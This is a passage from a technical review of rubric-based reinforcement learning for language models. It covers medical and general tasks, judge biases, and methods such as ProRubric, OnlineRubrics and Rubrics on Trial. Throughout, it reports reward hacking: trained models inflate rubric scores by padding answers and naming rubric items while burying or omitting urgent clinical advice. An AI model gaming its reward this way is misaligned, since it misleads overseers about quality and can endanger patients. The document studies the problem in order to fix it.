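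This is good evidence that the rubrics encouraged coverage much more than accuracy or concision, but it doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the lower ratings. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest retraining with different weights or added criteria for faults. They trained only one model in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where 76.1% of the rubric weight rewards content and 22.5% checks for faults. Excluding ties, the trained model won 67.8% of 718 prompts with the rubric, but the base model won 56.7% without it. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

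The researchers consider the smaller mismatch consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. Those rubrics could explain why the trained model won less often with the rubric, but not why it did better without it, because the judges didn't see the rubrics in that comparison and the model hadn't trained on them. A more likely reason is length, since the trained model's answers were only 1.7 times as long as the base model's on HealthBench, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts.

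### Whether the judges simply dislike length

Tests of similar judges suggest that a general bias against long or heavily formatted answers is unlikely to explain why the judges preferred the base model.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, almost the same length ratio as in the medical run. The bias score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Gemini and Claude strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and lists to plain text with the same content, while GPT-4o preferred them only slightly.

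These are older models from the same three companies, but the evidence on newer ones is similar. *Reliability without Validity* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between their verdicts and the difference in length between answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. On average, the judges chose it in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. The longer answers may also have had better content, but the judges showed no sign of disliking length.

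The instructions in the medical study are a more serious concern. The judges didn't have the rubric for each question, but they had detailed general criteria. Two of these, conciseness and relevance, penalise padding, and only completeness rewards coverage. The judges also had to pay special attention to factual errors and rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. A judge following these instructions could well prefer the base model even if a judge asked only to pick the better answer would not.

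The simple average of the five quality ratings fell by 0.79 points, and conciseness accounts for 0.58 of that. Without conciseness and relevance, the average hardly changes, because the gain in completeness cancels the losses in factual correctness and safety. The case for the base model therefore depends heavily on how much a reader values a short, focused answer. The judges didn't have to average the qualities, so we can't tell from these averages how they reached their overall ratings.

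Even the rating for factual correctness depends partly on length, because it is based on the number of mistakes. An answer with one or two incorrect claims gets a 5, and an answer with five or more gets a 1. Suppose one claim in ten is wrong in both models' answers. A base answer with 20 claims would contain two mistakes and get a 5, while a trained answer with 55 claims would contain five or six and get a 1.

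The researchers' analysis of individual claims fits this explanation. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria that reward content tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.204), but the share of claims that were incorrect did not rise (−0.008). The trained model may have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The extra mistakes are still a fault in medical advice, since a patient could act on any of them.

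Length doesn't fully explain the drop in overall ratings. The medical answers from the strong-grader run lengthened more than the science answers from the weak-grader run, but their overall rating fell less. The comparison is rough because the two runs used different questions, but it suggests that grading errors during training made answers worse in ways other than length.

Mahmoud and colleagues controlled for position by swapping the answers, and used judges from three companies. They did not control for length in the comparison itself, whereas the later study *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its comparison with the same length limit for both models. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not have people compare the trained model's answers with the base model's. The experts' labels show how well the panel could apply a rubric, but not whether doctors or patients would agree with its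 preference for the base model.

A useful follow-up would shorten the trained model's answers to the length of the base model's without correcting any mistakes, then have doctors compare the two models' answers without a rubric. If the trained model won, its main problem would be padding, and the rubric would need a criterion for concision. If it still lost, the rubric would need stronger checks on accuracy or relevance.

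## A clinical-advice model that covers more and answers worse

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that their rubrics left out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar mismatch in clinical advice but attributes it to the way points are added up. When a reward is a weighted sum, an answer can miss the most important decision and regain the lost points by meeting a few easy criteria.

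### Coverage and appropriateness

The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions from RubricHub, the dataset that Mahmoud and colleagues used. For each question, the model wrote eight answers. The judge, Doubao-mini, checked each answer against a rubric of roughly 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria the answer met. The researchers repeated the training three times for each model, with different random seeds.

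They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians in 60 countries. Each model wrote one reply per conversation, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the replies for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage score uses criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. The appropriateness score uses 34 criteria that physicians agreed on for recurring situations. These criteria, which include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, were never used in training.

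| Model | Coverage, base | Coverage, trained | Appropriateness, base | Appropriateness, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 32.1 | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.4 | 36.4 | 62.5 | 29.5 |

Coverage rose by about five points at both sizes. Appropriateness fell by 28 points for the smaller model and 33 for the larger one, in both cases to less than half its starting value, although one of the smaller model's three runs ended just over half, at 28.4. Coverage rose and appropriateness fell in every run. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 of 300 steps.

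One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Under the first, an emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the parent from seeking care. Under the second, the answer must either ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation.

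The size of the fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge. In scores from Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, appropriateness fell 8 points and coverage rose 18. In scores from GPT-5.6-luna, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure), so its scores deserve some trust, but the direction of the change is more certain than the 28-point figure.

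The researchers also had judges compare the trained and base models' answers without a rubric, in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the base model in 65.7% of the decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. These figures exclude ties and pairs where the verdict changed with the order, which made up almost a third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 300 comparisons. Counting each excluded pair as half a win for each model lowers the base model's share to 60.8% and 85.5%, respectively. The researchers told the judges to consider unnecessary length, so these comparisons share a weakness with those of Mahmoud and colleagues.

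This study gives a clearer reason to rule out the change from single scores to comparison as the cause. The judge scored one answer at a time on both the coverage criteria and the physicians' criteria, and the scores on the physicians' criteria also favoured the base model. The criteria therefore mattered more than whether the judge saw one answer or two.

### How small points hide a missing decision

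One training question comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. An answer gets 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, 8 for stating that the pain followed the accident, and 7 for describing whiplash or neck strain as a common injury.

Suppose an answer earns 100 points, including the 10 for warning signs, but doesn't mention whiplash or restate the accident. Its score is 100/233, or 42.9%. Now remove the warning signs and add the two easy remarks:

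$$\frac{100 - 10 + 8 + 7}{233} = 45.1\%$$

The score goes up, although the patient no longer learns when to go to hospital. Extra material can also do harm when the model keeps the warning signs. If it puts a long passage on whiplash before them, it gains 7 points, and no criterion deducts points for making the urgent advice harder to find.

Each of the 32 criteria is clear, and a judge could apply them all correctly. The fault is in the assumption that points for one criterion can make up for points lost on another. Training makes this worse because restating the accident is much easier to learn than recognising an emergency, and earns a similar reward.

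Many developers rely on this assumption. *CLR-voyance* (2026) uses the same formula to train models for decisions about hospital patients, although its rubrics penalize unsafe or distracting advice. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines the better answer as the one that satisfies more criteria. Under that definition, the car-accident answer that omits the warning signs is better, because it lost one criterion and gained two.

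### Editing answers before training

The researchers showed that a developer can find this fault without training a model. They took the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained models do, and measured how the reward changed. They also paraphrased each answer to see how much the reward changes when the meaning stays the same.

The table shows the average change on a 100-point scale. In the raw-AND and ProRubric columns, the criteria are in groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the last column, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating.

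| Edit | Weighted sum | raw-AND | ProRubric | Single rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With a weighted sum, merely naming an item raises the reward by 7.3 points, and recommending a needless test doesn't lower it. Training on this reward therefore encourages a model to mention as many things as possible. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric also penalizes recommending a needless test.

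None of the four methods deducts many points when the key advice is removed. Small weights can't fully explain this. In the car-accident rubric, removing the warning signs should lower the score by 10/233, or 4.3 points, and grouping should increase the deduction, yet raw-AND deducted only 0.8. The base model's answers may already have failed the affected groups, so there were no points left to deduct. The judge may also have kept giving credit for advice that had been removed.

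Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found that judges often give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived, and the judge accepted an answer that only said guidelines differ between regions.

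A developer who runs such a test should therefore look at the verdict on each criterion as well as the total. If the judge still marks the criterion as met after the deletion, the judge or the criterion's wording needs work. If the judge withdraws the credit but the total hardly changes, the fault is in how the criteria are weighted or added up.

### Grouping the criteria

The proposed replacement is called ProRubric, short for protocol-level rubrics. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail that group whatever else it contains. The judge then gives one verdict for each group:

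$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k G_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of the criteria in group $k$, and $G_k$ is 1 if the answer meets the whole description and avoids the failure, and 0 otherwise.

The 32 car-accident criteria become four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer loses all 59 emergency points, a quarter of the total, if it presents the situation as non-urgent or leaves out something essential to that group. Mentioning whiplash earns nothing unless the answer also meets the rest of the group on possible causes.

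This means the reward favours completing one group of criteria over meeting some of the criteria in several groups. Suppose a group has four criteria and the model meets each one half the time, independently of the others. It meets all four in one case out of 16. If it learns to meet one criterion every time, its success rate rises only to one in eight. But if it already meets the other three every time, the same improvement raises its success rate from one half to 1, a gain eight times as large.

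ProRubric changes both the wording and the grouping of the criteria, so the researchers designed raw-AND to separate the two effects. Raw-AND uses the same groups but keeps every criterion word for word and tells the judge that all of them must hold. The researchers also trained models on a single rating from 1 to 10 for the whole rubric, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

The next table gives the averages of three runs with the smaller model.

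| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, revised weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| raw-AND | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Single rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

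The researchers kept the same criteria but replaced the weighted sum. Raw-AND recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and a single rating recovered 38%, and coverage also rose. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving formatting and duplicate criteria no weight didn't help. This is good evidence that the weighted sum caused some of the loss.

It is only part of the cause, because more than 60% of the loss remained under every method. Points still add up between ProRubric's groups, so longer answers still score higher. When judges compared answers from ProRubric and the base model without using a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric in two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model in 80%. A developer who switched to ProRubric could still end up with a model that scores higher than the base model but loses to it in direct comparison.

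The simplest alternative, a single rating, also did as well as ProRubric without generating groups. It gave nearly identical results for the smaller model and slightly higher appropriateness for the larger one (47.6 against 45.8). ProRubric's verdicts are easier to inspect because they show which part of an answer failed, but these results don't show that its grouping makes better medical models.

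Grouping has drawbacks too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which classifies faults in medical benchmarks, counts bundling several requirements into one criterion as a fault because the judge can't give consistent partial credit. In the car-accident rubric, the emergency group also fails if the answer doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking. This advice is sensible before possible surgery, but an answer that sends the patient to hospital without it gets the same zero as one that tells the patient to stay at home.

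Large groups also give the model less to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, so the model learned nothing from those sets. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. The researchers didn't measure whether ProRubric made judging more expensive during training.

### Whether length or a missing criterion explains the rest

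*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length isn't the cause, because halving the length limit left appropriateness almost unchanged. That conclusion is too strong, since the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's. Another experiment penalised the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour. With the strongest penalty, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote answers averaging 4,100 characters and scored 49.3 for appropriateness, but its coverage rose only to 28.4. The researchers reasonably interpret this as the model having nearly stopped learning, so the experiment doesn't show how normal-length answers with better content would score.

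Length doesn't explain everything either. ProRubric's answers were longer than those written under the halved limit, yet scored almost ten points higher on appropriateness. When the ProRubric and weighted-sum models were both limited to 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric in 83% of decided pairs.

The paper's abstract also says the medical criteria were not to blame, but one of the paper's experiments suggests that they were incomplete. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with raw-AND. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1.

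The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the new criterion is nearly the same as what the test measures. That is a sound reason not to credit the method with the gain, but a developer who wants appropriate answers should still include the criterion. The result also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. These rubrics lacked an important criterion and combined their existing ones badly, and fixing both faults worked better than fixing either alone.

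The training questions didn't cause the problem. The researchers also trained a model to imitate answers published with RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the base model, and matched ProRubric on coverage. So a weighted sum can be safe for picking one of six finished answers but harmful as a target for hundreds of training steps. Imitation did, however, lower the larger model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions by 12 points.

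The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a separate medical project, supports part of this account. Its developers trained a much larger model, based on Gemma-4-31B, once with a weighted sum and once with a single rating, and tested both versions on HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations written by clinicians. The weighted-sum version scored 68.3 against 64.1, with answers about twice as long. After a deduction for length, it scored 44.6 against 53.5. *MDIA* (2026) describes the deduction as about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. This confirms that a weighted sum can reward length, but it doesn't show that the longer answers suited patients less, because the deduction depends only on the number of characters.

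Training on health rubrics doesn't always produce long answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers averaged 683 tokens for the original model and 425 for a model trained on human-written rubrics.

### Beyond clinical advice

The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. They scored appropriateness in all four fields with the same four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and including only useful material. The table shows the effect of training on a weighted sum. The comparison columns give the base model's share of decided pairs in comparisons made without a rubric.

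| Field | Change in appropriateness | Base preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Reward for naming an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% | +7.3 |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% | +2.4 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.3 |

Medicine was the only field in which both judges preferred the base model. In science, they reached nearly opposite results on the same answers. The trained science model's answers were more complete but also more repetitive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the completeness as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A developer who had used only one of these judges would have been confident in its result without being able to tell whether it was right.

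The editing test predicted the problem in medicine but not the pattern across fields. Naming an item earned no points in science, where criteria often require a derivation, yet appropriateness still fell. The researchers explain this with another edit, adding correct but unrequested material, which raised the science reward by 10.8 points. But the same edit raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, and they don't explain why writing improved. The test is therefore useful for finding easy ways to earn points, but not for predicting whether a model will get worse.

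How well each remedy worked also varied by field. In dialogue, changing only how the criteria were combined worked about as well as ProRubric. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while raw-AND, a single rating, and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2. The science rubrics are also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria per question, so it isn't clear whether the subject or the kind of rubric caused the difference.

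A weighted sum suits tasks in which each extra item is useful. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer surveys the scientific literature, the smaller model scored higher with the weighted sum (62.9) than with ProRubric (61.1), because the ProRubric answers sometimes left out minor methods.

Other researchers keep more of the summed score but limit when an answer can earn credit. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, withdraws all credit if an answer commits a listed error. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) marks some criteria as prerequisites, so an answer can't earn full credit for a later step without the earlier one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit until an answer meets a minimum number of criteria. A minimum suits this problem less well, because an answer can reach it by meeting easy criteria while missing the critical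 one.

Medical schools have long had the same problem when examining students. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes practical exams in which a student can earn many checklist marks, miss something essential and still pass. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, checklist scores for 144 trainees correlated at only 0.19 with examiners' overall ratings of the same performance. The checklist was also unreliable, which would lower the correlation even if its items together measured the right thing.

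## Rewriting a rubric from head-to-head comparisons

In the clinical-advice study, adding one criterion on appropriateness recovered part of what training had lost. The researchers could write that criterion because they already knew what their test measured. Developers usually have to find out what their rubric lacks, and one way is to compare two answers with similar scores and identify how they differ.

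*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automates this search and repeats it throughout training. Its method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria to the rubric when two models' answers differ in ways it doesn't cover.

### From a difference to a criterion

In one of Rezaei and colleagues' examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky and no points for anything else. Two answers describe this test, so both get full marks. One also says that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider useful. The other also says that the solid produced is slightly soluble in acidic conditions, which they consider accurate but unnecessary.

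At each training step, OnlineRubrics handles a prompt as follows:

1. The model in training and a comparison model both answer the prompt. The comparison model is either the base model or the trained model from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads eight pairs of answers, one from each model, along with the existing rubric. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and looks for signs that an answer is gaming the rubric.
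3. It turns these differences into criteria, each with a positive whole-number weight. Every new criterion must come from something in one of the two answers.
4. A second prompt merges duplicates from the eight comparisons, which leaves about eight new criteria.
5. GPT-4.1-mini grades the trained model's answers on the old and new criteria together, and training reinforces the answers that score above average.

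Suppose the new criteria for the limewater question give 3 points for saying that the test is specific to carbon dioxide and 2 points for leaving out irrelevant facts. The first answer then scores 14/14 and the second 9/14, or 0.64. The new weights must be positive, so the method can't deduct points for a fault and instead gives points for avoiding it.

However, the remark that Rezaei and colleagues want to reward in this example is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A criterion based on that remark would train the model to repeat the mistake.

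In a real case from their data, the question asks for an economical way to make a ring-shaped compound from the chemical glyoxal. The human-written rubric has 51 positive points, and comparison with the base model added 13 criteria worth another 43. One of the new criteria gives 3 points for a concise answer, but others reward purification steps, reaction monitoring, cost analysis and advice on larger-scale production. Another gives 4 points for starting from glyoxal, which the original rubric already rewarded with 5. If a rubric's main fault is rewarding coverage too much, additions like these could make it worse.

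The new criteria apply only to the current step. When the prompt comes up again, the method returns to the original rubric and compares new answers. The criteria therefore reflect the model's current behavior, but they can miss a fault that doesn't appear in any of the eight pairs.

### How much omitted criteria can distort training

Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for filling gaps in a rubric. Let $f_E$ record which of the rubric's criteria an answer meets, with 1 for met and 0 for not met, and let $f_I$ do the same for the criteria that the rubric omits. The weights are $w_E$ and $w_I$. The true reward $U$ and the rubric's reward $R$ are then

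$$U = w_E^\top f_E + w_I^\top f_I, \qquad R = w_E^\top f_E$$

Training uses the reward to calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$. If $g_U$ is the gradient under the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric's reward, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\|^2\right]}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the model's probability of giving answer $o$ to prompt $x$ is to small changes in the parameters. The last term, $\|w_I\|_1$, is the total absolute weight of the omitted criteria. The error in the gradient is therefore at most this weight multiplied by the sensitivity. The bound holds because the two rewards differ only by the points for omitted criteria, and an answer can't gain or lose more than their total absolute weight.

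The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, that the existing weights are right, and that the grader makes no mistakes. It also uses a simpler gradient than the actual training method, which rescales rewards within each group of answers and limits the size of each update. The clinical-advice study gives good reason to doubt that quality is a weighted sum.

The bound also assumes that every added criterion belongs in the rubric. By the same reasoning, a false criterion adds its own weight to the possible error. Suppose a rubric omits two criteria with weights of 3 and 2, so the possible error is 5. Adding the first criterion reduces it to 2, but also adding a false criterion with a weight of 4 raises it to 6.

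Leaving a quality out of the rubric affects training only if the model's answers differ on that quality. If they are all equally concise, omitting concision adds the same error to every score and doesn't change which answers training reinforces. This is a good reason to look for missing criteria in the differences between answers, although comparisons with an older model can also turn up qualities that no longer vary among the current model's answers.

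### Gains before and after length control

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same base model that Mahmoud and colleagues used. For the results below, they used 1,500 everyday prompts, each with a human-written rubric of about ten criteria. The rubric scores come from separate test prompts with human-written rubrics, so the model gets no direct credit for meeting the added criteria.

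All figures are percentages. The third column shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the model's answer to the base model's on the test prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public benchmarks in which a language model judges answers by comparing them.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Wins against base | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
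| None (base model) | 55.4 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 58.8 | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with base model | 62.7 | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
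| OnlineRubrics, compared with previous model | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The paper's text reports both 55.0 and 31.5 for the version that compares with the base model, but its table reports one for each version.

The base model's 39.0% appears to come from comparing it with itself. An answer won only if Gemini chose it in both orders, so many pairs had no winner and an equally good model would win about 39% of the time. The model trained on human-written rubrics won 62.2%, so it clearly beat its base. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite in medicine, but their judges had to rate concision and relevance. Here, Gemini was told to treat depth and level of detail as merits but to ignore length.

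AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers from GPT-4 Turbo. To control for length, it fits a statistical model that estimates the effect of length differences on the judge's verdicts, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. Human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points, but the length-controlled rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%. This suggests that almost all of the gain depended on longer answers.

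The extra text may have been useful even though the figure is flat, because length control can remove some of the credit for a useful explanation that makes an answer longer. But the result gives no evidence that the model would do better if it had to answer at the same length.

One version of OnlineRubrics raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.2 points over the base model, and the other raised it by 3.3. The fixed general criteria did nearly as well, reaching 30.3% compared with 30.4% for the version that uses the previous model. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Finding criteria for each prompt made a clear difference to the ordinary win rate, but not to the length-controlled one.

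The results also leave it unclear whether comparing answers helps. When o3-mini wrote criteria from one answer at a time, the rubric score was about the same as with OnlineRubrics, but the AlpacaEval win rate was six to seven points lower. Those single answers came from the base model, so o3-mini never saw the habits the model developed during training. The advantage of OnlineRubrics could therefore come from comparing pairs or from seeing the trained model's current answers.

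The researchers also trained models on science and mathematics questions with expert-written rubrics. One test, GPQA Diamond, has an answer key, so a judge's preference for long answers can't affect the scores. Accuracy was 34.7% for the base model, 36.2% after training with expert rubrics and 38.1% after training with the better version of OnlineRubrics. The last two figures differ by only about four of the test's 198 questions.

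### Testing a criterion with edited answers

OnlineRubrics adopts new criteria without checking whether they improve answers. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests every change before adopting it. Its system starts with an empty rubric, and in each of up to ten rounds, a language model proposes either adding a criterion or splitting an existing one.

To test a criterion, the system writes two pairs of answers. For the first pair, it writes a good answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer meets the criterion. For the second, it starts with the best answer the model can write without meeting the criterion, then edits it until it does. All four answers must satisfy the rest of the rubric. A judge then compares each pair twice, seeing only the task and the answers. The system adopts the criterion only if, in both pairs, the judge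 prefers the answer that meets it.

The second pair prevents a mistake that the first can easily cause. One question asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two steps. An answer that meets it shows why the other numbers aren't prime and then confirms 29. Removing the steps leaves only "Answer: (C)", so the judge prefers the original. But a good answer can meet the rest of the rubric in one step, by pointing out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Dividing this explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the judge declares a tie and the system rejects the criterion.

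Splitting can fix a criterion that is unclear because it combines several requirements. For the glyoxal question, OnlineRubrics produced a criterion that calls for specific and justified details such as yields, temperatures and reaction times. One judge might accept an answer that gives only temperatures, while another might insist on all three. A developer could replace this criterion with one for each detail. The system in *Rubrics on Trial* would remove the original and test each replacement separately, so it might keep the temperature criterion and reject the other two. If it rejected all three, the original would still be gone.

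Splitting a criterion changes how much it counts. Yang and colleagues give every criterion equal weight, so splitting one of four criteria into three raises its share of the score from a quarter to half. Developers who use weights can avoid this by dividing the original weight among the new criteria. Splitting also allows partial credit, which is a disadvantage if an answer is useful only when it meets all the requirements. It does little to clarify a word like "clear", which can remain vague in each new criterion.

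In one experiment, a language model added a plausible but harmful criterion to 200 HealthBench rubrics, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to choose between the original and altered versions. It was right only 15% of the time when it read the rubrics themselves, far below chance, but 76% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. This is a reason for developers to be cautious about a model's opinion of a rubric.

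The finished rubrics were also tested on picking the better of two answers with known preferences. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 71.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 79.2% for the full method. Removing the second pair lowered the full method's accuracy to 76.1%, and removing the first lowered it to 77.3%.

Comparing these edited answers is a substitute for training a model on each version of the rubric, which takes much more compute. The paper proves that the same rubric does better in both tests if training makes every answer satisfy the whole rubric while changing the model as little as possible. Real training can fall far short of this, as it did in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. A second proof allows for some failures, but still assumes that the model learns to satisfy the whole rubric with at least a set probability, rather than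 just the easy criteria.

### Poor answers that get full marks

Another way to find gaps in a rubric is to write bad answers that it doesn't penalize. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write answers that met every criterion but contained a serious fault. A judge confirmed the fault, and another model revised the rubric. The system kept the revision only if the bad answer lost points and a reviewer found that the other valid criteria were intact.

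In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so it needs a new criterion. In another, a rubric requires a definition of convergence without stating what a correct definition must include, so a wrong definition gets full marks. That criterion needs more precise wording, because splitting it wouldn't make it clear.

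When the system only described possible faults, without confirming them by writing an answer that had them, average accuracy on the nine test sets fell from 77.1% to 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, it was 69.1%, below the 74.7% for rubrics written directly from the question. The researchers suggest that repairs for unconfirmed faults can penalise valid answers.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

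A rubric can also fail because its criteria are too easy for strong answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers do the most damage in training. Developers usually include a penalty for moving too far from the base model. In the standard theory, the trained model's probability of writing an answer is then proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

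where $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The exponential favours the highest-scoring answers heavily, so their order matters most.

Suppose the true quality of the base model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With a perfect reward, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the trained model a win rate of 90.0% against its base. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worse half of the answers lowers the win rate only to 89.8%, while reversing its ranking of the better half lowers it to 59.5%.

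One system refines rubrics by comparing answers that are already strong. It scores a pool of answers, takes the top two, and asks GPT-4.1 to write criteria that distinguish them. It then rescores the pool and repeats the process. In one medical case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied. GPT-4.1 then wrote a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

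The next table shows the results of training on health questions. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the model being trained.

| Rubric used for training | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
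| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. The researchers chose this design so that differences between the rubric writer's preferences and the judge's wouldn't affect the results. But a higher win rate could then partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because physicians wrote its criteria, though its score can also reward coverage, as the clinical-advice study found.

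Even the refined rubrics had trouble with strong answers. On pairs of strong answers from Qwen3-8B, refining the rubrics with four great and diverse pairs raised agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences from 40.3% to 47.9%, counting ties as errors. On weaker answers, agreement rose from 66.2% to 69.8%. In longer training runs, better rubrics delayed the model's decline but didn't prevent it.

Three of these studies tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval, which allows a rough comparison of their gains over the base model. The next table gives these gains in percentage points. Two of the studies also ran their own versions of the method from *Chasing the Tail*.

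| Study | Rubrics used for training | Gain in win rate | Gain with length control |
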